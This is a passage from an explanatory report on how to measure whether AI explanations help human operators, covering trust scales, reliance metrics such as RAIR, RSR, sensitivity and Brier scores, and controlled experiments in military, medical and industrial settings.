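The explanation can also give away the answer in a prediction task. If the screen reads "launch tubes visible", anyone would predict "launcher". The Dagstuhl group sketched an experiment in which nurses decide which patient gets an available intensive-care bed. In an optional task at the end, the nurses would predict how the AI would rank patients in new cases, with an explanation shown beside each case. A good score might therefore come from reading the explanation rather than understanding the AI. Showing explanations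 during practice and withholding them during the test would be safer.

Scoring predictions as right or wrong works badly when the system has many possible outputs. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, asked 86 people to predict which of 36 squares a program would choose in a board game. A random guess has less than a 3% chance of being right. When nearly everyone is wrong, a study can easily miss a real difference between two kinds of explanation.

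Their solution is to give partial credit based on the values the program assigns to every move. Imagine a route planner that scores its best route 0.80, its second-best 0.79 and its worst 0.10. An operator who predicts the second-best route is off by 0.01, while one who predicts the worst is off by 0.70. Right-or-wrong scoring would mark both predictions wrong. The method needs a system that scores all its options, and not every supplier will reveal those scores. Two routes with nearly equal scores may also lead through different villages, so a small prediction error could still matter a great deal.

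Hoffman and colleagues caution against inferring too much from users' correct predictions of what the AI will do, because users who can always predict this may not need the AI.

### Curiosity

Users fill in the curiosity checklist when they ask for an explanation, ticking reasons such as "I want to understand what the AI will do next" or "I was surprised by the AI's actions and want to know what I missed". Designers can learn from the responses which questions to address on the screen. If most operators want to know why the system did not make some other decision, they need contrastive explanations, and a heat map won't help them much.

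The checklist provides no data on users who never ask for an explanation. Explanations can also suppress curiosity, for example by overwhelming people with detail or making them feel ignorant. Operators may therefore request fewer explanations because they have understood the system or because they have given up on it. Only another measure, such as a prediction task, could distinguish between these two causes.

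### Trust, once or throughout a mission

Users rate the eight statements in Hoffman and colleagues' trust scale from 1 to 5 after working with the system. The statements include "I am wary of the tool" and "I can count on it to be correct all the time". The scale measures how much users say they trust the system, not whether it deserves that trust, so a higher score is not necessarily better. For example, an operator who strongly agreed that the version of Maven in the Pentagon's 2024 figures was always correct would have been badly mistaken.

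Stumpf and colleagues object that this questionnaire tends to include concepts other than trust. They don't say which, but they may mean those behind the statements about the tool's speed and about liking to use it.

Hoffman and colleagues concede another weakness: existing scales, including theirs, treat trust as a fixed state, and researchers have typically measured it once, at the end. They suggest having users rate selected statements repeatedly during the work.

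Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, went further and collected trust ratings throughout a simulated mission. Their 28 participants, half of them pilots with military backgrounds, sat in an F-16 simulator and directed four drones against enemy air defences. A tablet combined the drones' sensor readings into a confidence score for each of five possible targets, some of which were decoys. A score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could rate their trust from 1 to 5 on the tablet at any time, and the rating panel blinked after 45 seconds without a rating. In a 15-minute mission, that makes about 20 ratings.

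The trust ratings roughly followed the quality of the advice. They averaged 3.82 in missions where the recommendations were good or started out good, and 2.37 where they were bad or started out bad. But when the quality changed partway through a mission, in either direction, the ratings did not change significantly. The measure may have been too coarse to pick up a change in trust, or it may have correctly recorded that participants stuck to their first impressions. Sticking to first impressions would be a serious problem in a real mission, and the rating would be useful for detecting it.

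The link to performance is less convincing. Scielzo and Lin report no significant relationship between the continuous ratings and performance in their results section, but say in their discussion that the two were related. Scores on a longer questionnaire, given after each mission, did correlate with how accurately participants told targets from decoys (r = 0.41). This doesn't show that trust improved performance, because good advice would raise both. The experiment also did not compare different explanations, so it can't show whether the score would change with the explanation. Both researchers work for CAE, the simulation and training company that funded the study, so an independent replication would be useful.

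They also tried to measure trust with a wrist sensor, which would not interrupt participants. The simulator's metal shell interfered with the signal, and they lost much of the data. The remaining data showed a small difference in heart rate around the moments when participants learned whether a decision had been right, but heart rate can't be used to tell whether someone has become more trusting or more suspicious.

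### Joint performance

Testers measure joint performance by counting outcomes instead of asking for opinions. They might record how many vehicles the operator and the detector identify correctly in an hour, or how many practice cases an operator needs to reach a set standard. Hoffman and colleagues also suggest measuring how easily users can correct the system and repeating the test with its explanations disabled.

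This is the only one of the six measures that shows whether the work itself got better, but it does not show why. Operators may identify more vehicles because they understood the explanations, or because an extra panel on the screen made them slow down and look at the image again. If the second is true, a reminder to look twice would be cheaper to build than explanations.

Hoffman and colleagues consider adoption, or how easy it is to get people to start using a system, perhaps the most powerful and direct test. This seems wrong for armed forces, where a commander can order a unit to use the system. Even when use is voluntary, adoption is a doubtful sign of quality, since Hoffman and colleagues accept that many users may be satisfied with shallow explanations.

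### Why none transfers to a military unit

The US Army has tried to adapt trust questionnaires for soldiers, with limited success. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues work at an Army weapons laboratory assigned to measure trust in armed drones and robots. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), they write that the general questions on published scales fail to capture "the unique nuances of trust in weapon systems in battle". Researchers validated those scales mostly on civilians or on young military personnel with little experience of soldiering.

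The laboratory wrote its own questions with help from experienced soldiers at West Point. Some asked whether a soldier would prefer the AI or a "battle buddy" for jobs such as providing covering fire. The team collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, ranging from a table-top wargame to live firing. It then used data from three of the events in a factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers rise and fall together. Three groups concerned following the mission plan, the danger of the device, and how the device compared with a soldier. The last group contained positive questions about trust but ran in the opposite direction from what the team expected. Mezzacappa and colleagues conclude that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust", partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

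Hardware failures also make ratings harder to interpret. One live-fire exercise ended when all three drones had broken, and a soldier's rating after such a day may reflect the airframe more than the software. An analyst at a screen has different concerns, so even a corrected questionnaire for armed robots would need new validation before anyone used it for systems that recommend targets.

The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) is probably the closest to a ready-made military scale. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, developed it because researchers could until recently learn about trust only by watching whether people relied on a system (Porter and Fealing, 2022, *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*). Its developers tested it on military-affiliated people as well as civilians, so the complaint about civilian samples applies to it less.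 However, it measures trust in a system as a whole, not whether an explanation was true or whether an operator understood it. Mezzacappa and colleagues also include it among the scales they find too general for battle.

Measuring anything during a mission also interferes with the crew's work. *Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making* (Roth, Klein and colleagues, 2022) reviews the options for the US Army's aeromedical laboratory. It covers measures of *situation awareness*, which is what a pilot has noticed, what she takes it to mean and what she expects to happen next. One established technique is to freeze the simulation, blank the screen and question the pilot about the situation. Another is to leave the simulation running and signal that a question is waiting, so that she can answer when she has a moment. The delay before she accepts the question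 serves as a measure of her workload. Neither technique would be acceptable to a crew under fire.

Asking people to rate their own awareness is less disruptive, but Roth and colleagues cite an analysis that found these ratings reflect people's confidence more than their awareness. Satisfaction scales have the same weakness. Expert observers sometimes do better. In one Army programme, they noticed when pilots missed a threat that passed through a sensor's view, or a message that a friendly unit was under fire. Neither the self-ratings nor the waiting questions had picked up these lapses.

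Some methods fit into military routine more easily. A tester can play the commander and ask the operator what she thinks the vehicle is and what she plans to do, as a real commander might. For complex simulations, Roth and colleagues suggest a debrief immediately afterwards, while people still remember what they noticed and why they acted. They recommend several measures together, and advise the laboratory to continue to "codify, operationalize, and validate" measures for its own aircraft.

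Civilian research can't simply fill the gap, because it has no agreed way to evaluate explanations. In a talk at Dagstuhl, Timo Speith reported that a review of 160 publications found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable AI, many of them overlapping or identical under different names. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) finds the same lack of agreed terms across eleven surveys from 2021 to 2025. Much of the field also never tests explanations on people, as a Pentagon-funded study reports in its title, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025).

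Speith also pointed out that studies of "understanding" may be measuring different things. The operator may understand the explanation "near a known launch site" and know what a launcher flag implies, yet not realise that the location alone would have been enough for the model to raise the flag. She would pass tests of whether she understood the explanation and the output, but fail one of whether she understood the model. Two studies of the same screen could therefore correctly report opposite results.

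There is also no agreed score that connects any of this to a mission. Stumpf and colleagues leave their definition of team performance "vague on purpose" because it depends so much on the task. Someone must also decide what score is good enough. Hoffman and colleagues observe that a spinal surgeon with a 90% success rate would be a miracle worker, while a surgeon who fell below that rate on carpal tunnel operations might be in trouble. They argue that such thresholds come from policy and can't be derived from the measures. The US traceability principle calls for "appropriate" understanding but sets no threshold, so a test team could measure an operator's mental model perfectly and still not know whether she had passed.

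### A purpose for each measure

These measures are still useful despite their limits. Stumpf and colleagues argue that the right measures depend on what the explanation is for. Developers who want to improve a model should check whether experts correct it better with explanations than without, and can largely ignore end users' satisfaction. For an audit, faithfulness and the auditor's actual understanding matter most, while reliance and joint performance are irrelevant. Stumpf and colleagues also list self-reported trust as a measure for auditors, which is odd because an auditor's job is to find faults whether or not she trusts the system.

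For decision support, they put performance and appropriate reliance first and treat the prediction task as optional. That may be reasonable for a nurse with one free bed, but a military operator is more likely to face untested conditions. Her ability to predict the system's failures is then one of the few indications of how she will cope.

In a military programme, the measures could serve these purposes:

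| Measure | Purpose | Who needs the result |
|---|---|---|
| Goodness checklist | Reject vague or incomplete explanations before recruiting operators | Developers |
| Satisfaction scale | Find wording and layouts that operators dislike or can't use | Interface designers |
| Mental-model interview | Find false beliefs about the system | Trainers |
| Prediction task | Check whether operators can foresee the system's errors | Trainers and testers |
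| Curiosity checklist | Decide which questions the screen should answer | Interface designers |
| Trust scale | Notice that a unit's attitude has shifted after training or a failure | Trainers and commanders |
| Continuous trust rating | Find the moment in a simulated mission when trust changed | Testers |
| Joint performance | Decide whether the system is worth fielding | Commanders and procurement staff |

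The best choice of product can depend on the purpose of the evaluation. Suppose operators rate their satisfaction with one version of the launcher detector's screen at 4.5 on average and with another at 3.2. They foresee 6 of the detector's 20 errors with the first version and 15 with the second. A designer who looks only at satisfaction would choose the first, while a trainer would choose the second and ask the designer to make it more pleasant to use.

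## How can an operator's calibration be calculated?

To calculate an operator's calibration, testers need to know how often she follows the detector's advice when it is right and how often she follows it when it is wrong. Her accuracy alone is not enough, because an operator who labels 82% of vehicles correctly with the detector's help may be good at spotting its mistakes or may accept almost everything it suggests. A trust questionnaire records only her opinion of the system.

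Researchers have not settled on one way to calculate an operator's calibration. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice appropriately, and found that the measures were still fragmented. However, 20 of the experiments used the same basic design, in which people make a judgement before they see any advice.

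### Judge, advise, judge

For the launcher detector, each case in such an experiment would have three steps:

1. The operator looks at the image without any advice and records her own label.
2. The screen shows the detector's label, with or without an explanation.
3. She records a final label, which may be the same as her first one or different.

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) adapted this design from research on how people take advice from one another. Kahn and colleagues used the design with West Point cadets, who had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received a recommendation and could revise their answer.

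The first label is necessary because an operator can agree with advice without relying on it. If she already thinks that a vehicle is a launcher and the detector agrees, her final answer doesn't show what she would have done if it had disagreed. Schemmer and colleagues therefore count only the cases in which the operator and the advice differ and one of them is right:

| First label | Advice | Final label | What the operator did |
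|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Switched correctly |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Relied too little on the advice |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Held firm correctly |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Relied too much on the advice |

They calculate two rates from these outcomes:

- *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is the share of cases with a wrong first label and right advice in which the operator switches.
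- *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is the share of cases with a right first label and wrong advice in which she does not switch.

Both rates run from 0 to 1, and a perfect operator would score 1 on both. An operator who always switched would have a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, while one who never switched would have the reverse. Neither would be judging the advice, so a high score on one rate means little without the other.

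### Two hundred vehicles

Suppose two comparable groups of operators each label 200 images, all of which show either a launcher or a crane truck. One group sees only the detector's advice, and the other also sees explanations. In both groups, the operators' first label and the advice are both right in 110 cases, only the advice is right in 50, only the operators are right in 30, and neither is right in 10. The operators alone would therefore score 70%, and the detector 80%. Suppose also that operators keep their label whenever the advice agrees with it.

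| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice, out of 50 | 30 | 42 |
| Held firm against wrong advice, out of 30 | 24 | 12 |
| RAIR | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| RSR | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Final labels that match the advice | 78% | 90% |
| Correct final labels, out of 200 | 110 + 30 + 24 = 164 | 110 + 42 + 12 = 164 |
| Final accuracy | 82% | 82% |

With explanations, operators accept right advice in 12 more cases and wrong advice in 12 more cases, so their accuracy stays the same while their agreement with the advice rises from 78% to 90%. They become three times as likely to abandon a correct label when the detector is wrong (18 cases out of 30, up from 6). If a trial reported only accuracy, readers would conclude that the explanations did nothing, and if it reported only agreement, they might conclude that the explanations had built trust.

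Schemmer and colleagues also propose a yes-or-no test, under which reliance is appropriate if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Both groups pass, since 82% is higher than 70% and 80%. The test helps decide whether the operators add anything to the detector, but it would not show that the explanations had changed their behaviour.

Published rates can also be hard to compare because researchers divide by different totals. Without explanations, operators gave up a correct label for wrong advice in 6 cases. That is 20% of the 30 cases in which they could have done so, but 7.5% of all 80 disagreements. Kahn and colleagues report the second kind of figure, as a share of all the trials they compared, so subtracting their rates of automation bias and algorithm aversion from 1 doesn't give RSR and RAIR. The traditional view, as *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation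 Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) calls it, counts any final label that matches wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the operator had chosen it before seeing the advice. This would add the 10 cases in which neither the operator nor the advice was right, and make the rate 16 out of 40, or 40%.

### Sensitivity and bias

Explanations can raise RAIR by helping operators recognise good advice or by making them readier to accept any advice. *Signal detection theory*, developed for problems such as picking out a radar echo from noise, separates these effects. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to people who disagree with an AI system. A *hit* is a switch to right advice, and a *false alarm* is a switch to wrong advice. The hit rate is therefore RAIR, and the false-alarm rate is 1 − RSR.

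The theory assumes that each piece of advice seems more or less convincing to the operator, and that she switches if it is convincing enough to pass her threshold. Right advice is more convincing on average, but the two overlap, so any threshold lets through some wrong advice and blocks some right advice. If both follow bell curves of the same width, the rates are enough to calculate two quantities:

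d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a distance from the centre of a standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. *Sensitivity*, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. It is 0 if the operator follows right and wrong advice equally often, and grows as she gets better at telling them apart. *Bias*, c, is the position of her threshold. It is positive if she tends to reject advice and negative if she tends to accept it.

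The group without explanations has a hit rate of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20. Since z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.20) is −0.84, its sensitivity is about 1.1 and its bias is 0.29. The group with explanations has a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.60, which give a sensitivity of 0.74 and a bias of −0.62. The explanations made operators much more willing to accept advice but no better, and perhaps worse, at telling whether it is right.

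The drop in sensitivity is uncertain because each group had only 80 disagreements. The drop is 0.35, with a standard error of about 0.45 if the cases are independent, so it could easily be chance. On the same assumption, the change in bias is 0.92 with a standard error of about 0.22, which is very unlikely to be chance. Testers could confidently report that the explanations made operators more accepting, but they would need several times as many cases to show that sensitivity had fallen.

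Berger and colleagues show that accepting more advice improves accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person, as the detector is here. If the explanations had changed the operators' bias in the same way but left their sensitivity at 1.1, final accuracy would have risen to about 84%. The loss of sensitivity cancelled this gain. The best threshold also depends on how much worse one error is than the other, here missing a launcher or striking a truck driver.

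Applying the same formulas to published results can change how we interpret them. Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. An AI system advised them, and for half of them it also highlighted the words that had influenced it. Without the highlighting, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%. The researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But people still switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice, so the high RSR reflected a general reluctance to switch. Their sensitivity, calculated from these averages, was about 0.04.

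With highlighting, RAIR rose to 38.9% and RSR hardly changed, at 69.5%, so sensitivity was about 0.23. These explanations may have informed people slightly, the opposite of what happened in the 200-vehicle example, but the rise in RAIR was only just statistically significant.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reported results closer to the example. Explanations increased the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

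People seem to be poor at telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice, even without explanations. Berger and colleagues analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting faked videos. When the AI disagreed with people, they accepted its advice 34% of the time if it was right and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong. These averages correspond to a sensitivity of only about 0.4 and a strong bias towards rejecting advice.

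Some researchers prefer a single number. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice. In the 200-vehicle example, this ratio falls from 3.0 to 1.4 with explanations, so it reflects the change. But an operator who followed 3% of right advice and 1% of wrong advice would also score 3.0, despite ignoring almost all of the detector's advice. It is safer to report RAIR and RSR alongside any summary number.

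### Calibration curves and the Brier score

RAIR, RSR and sensitivity treat each decision as a yes or a no. If operators also state how confident they are, testers can check that confidence with a *calibration curve*. They group the answers by stated confidence and plot the percentage correct in each group against stated confidence. The points lie on the diagonal if the two match at every level, for example if answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence.

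The same plot works for the detector's scores. In the contractor's haze tests, flags with scores near 0.87 were right in 55 of 100 cases, which gives a single point far below the diagonal. Testers should draw separate curves for clear weather and haze, because averaging the two could hide this failure.

Testers can also plot how often operators accept the advice at each level of the detector's confidence. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, ran an early experiment of this kind, in which people predicted, with a model's help, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They first checked that the model's confidence matched its accuracy, then told some participants that it was correct "N times out of 10" on similar people. This led participants to trust the model more when it was more likely to be right, but it did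 not improve their decisions.

The *Brier score* summarises stated confidence in one number:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

For each of N answers, pᵢ is the stated probability that the answer is right, and oᵢ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. Someone who is always certain and always right scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose that the operators in the 200-vehicle example also stated their confidence in each final label:

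| Group | Stated confidence | Cases | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 90% | 120 | 108 (90%) |
| Without explanations | 70% | 80 | 56 (70%) |
| With explanations | 95% | 160 | 136 (85%) |
| With explanations | 70% | 40 | 28 (70%) |

Both groups still have 164 correct labels. The operators without explanations are perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.138. Those with explanations are overconfident in most cases and score 0.152. If a commander asked the second group how sure they were, they would say "95%" about 24 vehicles that they had labelled wrongly.

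An operator who said "82%" about every vehicle would also be perfectly calibrated, but her answers would not help the commander decide which labels to check again. Her Brier score would be 0.148, worse than that of the group without explanations, because the score also improves when operators give higher confidence to the answers that are more likely to be right. Testers need the curve to see where confidence is too high or too low, and the score to see whether confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

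A Brier score can still miss a change in bias. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone and others had help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither Brier scores nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But people who received recommendations needed less evidence to say the theme was present, and the shift was largest when the recommendations came with explanations and signs of uncertainty (0.34, compared with 0.19 for recommendations alone).

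Benk and Miller's bias is a tendency to say "present" rather than to accept advice. With the launcher detector, operators with this bias would call more vehicles launchers, whatever the detector had recommended. A test team should calculate both this bias and the tendency to accept advice, since an operator could accept right and wrong advice in sensible proportions and still be too ready to call a vehicle a launcher.

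### What the calculations leave out

All these measures require testers to know what each vehicle really was. They can arrange this in an exercise, but in a war the military may never find out. Even if a unit inspects everything it strikes, it learns little about the vehicles it left alone, so it can't tell how often operators were right to reject a flag.

An exercise may also contain far more errors than normal use, because testers need enough wrong advice to measure RSR. Schemmer and colleagues chose their reviews so that the advice was wrong half the time, although their model was 86% accurate. Such frequent errors could make people more careful than they would be with a system that rarely fails. Kahn and colleagues cite a literature review that found people made more automation bias errors when a system was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

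Even so, wrong advice is often scarce in experiments. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones, of which 6 were wrong. Average RSR was 0.57 without explanations, 0.29 with a dashboard of explanations and 0.11 with a chatbot that explained the alerts. At face value, the results mean that people in all three groups followed wrong advice more often than right advice. But a participant who at first judged only two of the wrong alerts correctly could only score 0, 0.5 or 1, and scores varied widely between people. The exact values are therefore unreliable, but the drop in RSR is large enough to take seriously.

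Small counts also cause a problem for signal detection, because they can produce rates of 0 or 1, for which z is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the usual correction, which adds 0.5 to the count of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of cases. An operator who followed none of two pieces of wrong advice would get a false-alarm rate of 0.5/3, or 17%, which is usable but mostly reflects the correction. *Interacting with fallible AI* instead estimates a range of plausible values for sensitivity and bias, which shows how uncertain they are when wrong advice is rare.

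Recording a first judgement is the biggest problem because, as Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge, it "changes the task itself". An operator who has committed to "crane truck" has studied the image and may be reluctant to change her mind, which would lower RAIR and raise RSR. If operators in the field see the detector's box as soon as the image appears, they will probably accept wrong advice more often than operators did in the test.

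Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, therefore study decisions in which the person sees the case and the advice together. They score the quality of reliance by comparing final accuracy with the worst and best accuracy possible at that level of agreement with the advice. This needs no first judgement, but the score may not show the effect of explanations. In the 200-vehicle example, it is 0.60 both with and without them. Schemmer and colleagues suggest estimating the missing first judgement from data on people who labelled the same cases without advice. A test team could have a separate group of operators label the images, but would then know only how often operators in general get an image wrong, not what a particular operator would have said.

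A unit could also keep the first judgement in its normal procedure, so that the test matched the work. Berger and colleagues found that it was better still not to show people the advice. One person and the AI judged each case separately, and a second person settled any disagreement. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. But the second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, and a targeting cell may not have the staff for that.

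RAIR and RSR also exclude cases in which the operator and the advice agree, including the 10 in which both are wrong. A good explanation may be most valuable in these cases. If the screen showed that a flag rested on a ten-year-old database entry, an operator who had made the same mistake might reconsider. If the analysts at Minab did miss the new walls, as former officers have said, they made this type of error, because they and the database agreed. Testers should count separately how often an explanation leads operators to reject a label that they and the system both got wrong.

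The rates also do not cover launchers that the detector fails to flag. Kahn and colleagues say that their experiment could not assess these errors of omission. Adding unflagged vehicles to the design would not solve this, because it makes the operator examine every image before she learns what the system found. In the field, the danger is that she never looks. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that the best strategy with an alerting system uses a lower threshold for accepting a target after an alert and a higher one when there has been none. To measure how operators act when the detector gives no alert, testers would have to hide launchers that it misses, let operators search whole scenes with and without it, and compare how many of those launchers they find.

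## Do explanations improve decisions in controlled experiments?

Explanations have improved people's decisions in some controlled experiments, but in others they made no difference or led people to accept more wrong advice. To isolate the effect of explanations, researchers have to give everyone the same advice and show explanations to only some participants. If they compare explained advice with no advice, the result includes the benefit of the advice itself, and comparing two kinds of explanation only tells them which works better.

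Experiments with people are rare in this field: MIT Lincoln Laboratory found them in only 126 of 18,254 papers.

### What DARPA's programme found

*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), a retrospective by the programme's managers and evaluator, reports that about 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments. The other 10,800 worked on their own, for example through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk.

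DARPA originally planned for each team to test its system on one of two common problems, but decided it would learn more from a wider range of tasks. However, comparing a result from radiology with one from a computer game can't show which technique is better. The programme also failed to produce a computational model of how explanation works, which Gunning and colleagues say "proved to be a bridge too far", and it found no technique that suits every user.

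There is evidence that work on explanations can make the models themselves more accurate. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 presentation by Matt Turek, describes a technique that compares the evidence behind a label with the evidence the classifier relied on in training. The technique raised accuracy on a set of aircraft images from 87.5% to 88.9%. An operator would benefit from the better labels even if she never saw an explanation.

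Turek also lists what the programme learned about users. They prefer systems that explain their decisions. Explanations improve users' performance only if the task is difficult enough for an explanation to help. Explanations help more when the AI is wrong and are particularly valuable in unusual cases, but the effort of interpreting them can make performance worse. These lessons are plausible, but Turek gives no effect sizes, and the report he cites dates from May 2019, about halfway through the programme.

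In another of his examples, radiologists saw sample images that a program had selected to explain how an algorithm detects a collapsed lung. They could then predict the algorithm's answer better than they could diagnose the condition. Similarly, an operator could learn to predict which vehicles the detector will flag without getting better at recognising launchers.

### Games and planning tasks

Madumal and colleagues tested whether explanations helped people predict what an AI agent would do. They recruited 120 people through Mechanical Turk and split them evenly into four groups. Everyone watched clips of an agent playing StarCraft II. One group got no explanations, and another learned which game variables an action was likely to increase. The other two got explanations from an action influence graph, a diagram of how actions affect the game, in either a short or a more detailed form.

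Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action in each. They got two points for a correct answer, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer. Those who had seen the short causal explanations averaged 10.90 points out of 16, compared with 10.20 for the detailed ones, 8.97 for the lists of variables and 8.53 for no explanations. The averages hardly changed when "I don't know" earned nothing. Under that scoring, people predicted about 5.5 of the 8 actions correctly with the short causal explanations and 4.2 without any.

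Only the short causal explanations were significantly better than no explanation. Participants who saw them did not differ significantly in their trust in the agent or rate their own understanding significantly higher, so a questionnaire would not have detected the improvement. The experiment shows that participants learned something about how the agent tends to behave, but because they had no decisions to make, it does not show that they would have used its advice well.

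The final experiment on CAMEL, the method that builds explanations by changing the game and recording how the agent reacts, did include a decision. Players had to defend a base in a small StarCraft II game with two groups of five marines. They could control both groups themselves or hand one to an AI agent. They earned 20 points for each surviving marine and up to 100 more depending on the condition of a supply depot.

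Druce and colleagues had deliberately given the agent faults that made it fail in about a third of the attacks. One fault made it stop fighting and walk towards the enemy whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants played alone, then with the agent, and then with the agent again after studying CAMEL's explanations of recorded games.

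After the explanations, participants had better mental models and scored higher with the agent. They used it more when it was likely to do well and less when it was likely to fail. Some also used their own marines to lure enemies out of the bottom left so that the agent would keep fighting. Druce and colleagues found no significant improvement without explanations.

Participants' earlier beliefs about the agent were often badly wrong and hard to change. Some saw a few failures, decided that the "AI is terrible" and were reluctant to use it. Others attributed human feelings to it, saying for instance that it was "scared of the big enemies". Some understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human player would fail in that way. Similarly, an operator of the launcher detector who knows that no analyst would identify a vehicle by its shadow might reject a correct explanation that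 the detector did so.

The CAMEL experiment is good evidence that people can act on a causal explanation, but it is hard to tell how much the explanations helped. Druce and colleagues report neither the number of participants nor the size of the improvement. Participants also received a great deal of coaching. An experimenter led them through the interface, and they read explanations aloud and reflected on what they meant. The same hour of coaching with recorded games but no explanations might have produced some of the gain. The planted faults were also unusually easy to explain, because each followed a rule that can be stated in one sentence.

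The University of Melbourne's *Explaining AI decisions* describes experiments that are closer to military planning. Researchers led by Tim Miller and funded by Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group developed a way to extract a planning agent's decision process and present it to commanders. People who allocated resources with the agent's help performed better and trusted it more with explanations than without. This is the right comparison, but the university's summary gives no numbers and doesn't say who took part. The increase in trust is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent was right.

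### The same score, with and without a heat map

The strongest evidence that explanations help comes from two randomised experiments with professionals. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports both, one with 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland and the other with 113 radiologists in the United States. The workers inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. The radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which contained at least one.

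All participants saw an AI score from 0 to 100 for each image, and some, chosen at random, also saw a heat map of the areas that supposedly mattered to the score. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of defective or diseased cases people caught and the share of normal cases they correctly passed.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heat map |
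|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Followed right advice | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Seconds per image | 5.01 | 4.88 | 10.71 | 10.29 |

With heat maps, the factory workers followed more of the AI's correct advice and rejected more of its wrong advice, without taking longer. Nearly three-quarters of them did better than the AI alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%.

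The radiologists improved in a different way, following right advice more often but also wrong advice somewhat more often. They caught the same share of lesions with or without heat maps, so their whole gain came from correctly clearing more healthy patients. Judging from the averages, they cleared about 77% of the healthy X-rays with the maps and 68% without. Much of this gain could have come from being more willing to accept advice that was usually right. Explanations also reduced algorithm aversion among Israeli military personnel, according to a study abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

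The heat map showed workers which of the many parts on a circuit board looked wrong, which they couldn't tell from a score of 40. Senoner and colleagues argue that it gave people no extra information "from an AI perspective", because the score was the same. But the improvement may have come from knowing where to look rather than why the AI gave the score. A plain box around the suspected defect might have worked as well. The launcher detector already draws a box around the vehicle, so a heat map might help its operator less than it helped the factory workers.

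Defects and lesions were also more common in the experiments than in the participants' normal work. This applied to both groups, so it doesn't undermine the comparison, but the benefit could differ when defects or lesions are rare.

### Drone alerts and military logistics

In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment on possible cyberattacks against drones, explanations improved participants' accuracy but also made them more likely to accept wrong advice. The participants had experience with AI or machine learning but were not necessarily drone operators or security analysts. They reviewed the alerts after the event, and the experiment's chatbot drew on the same explanations as its dashboard.

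The dashboard showed Shapley values and general trends in how each feature affects the probability of an attack. It also gave counterfactuals and let people change an input to see the effect on the verdict. The researchers included alerts on which the system was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence, so that people couldn't rely on its confidence alone.

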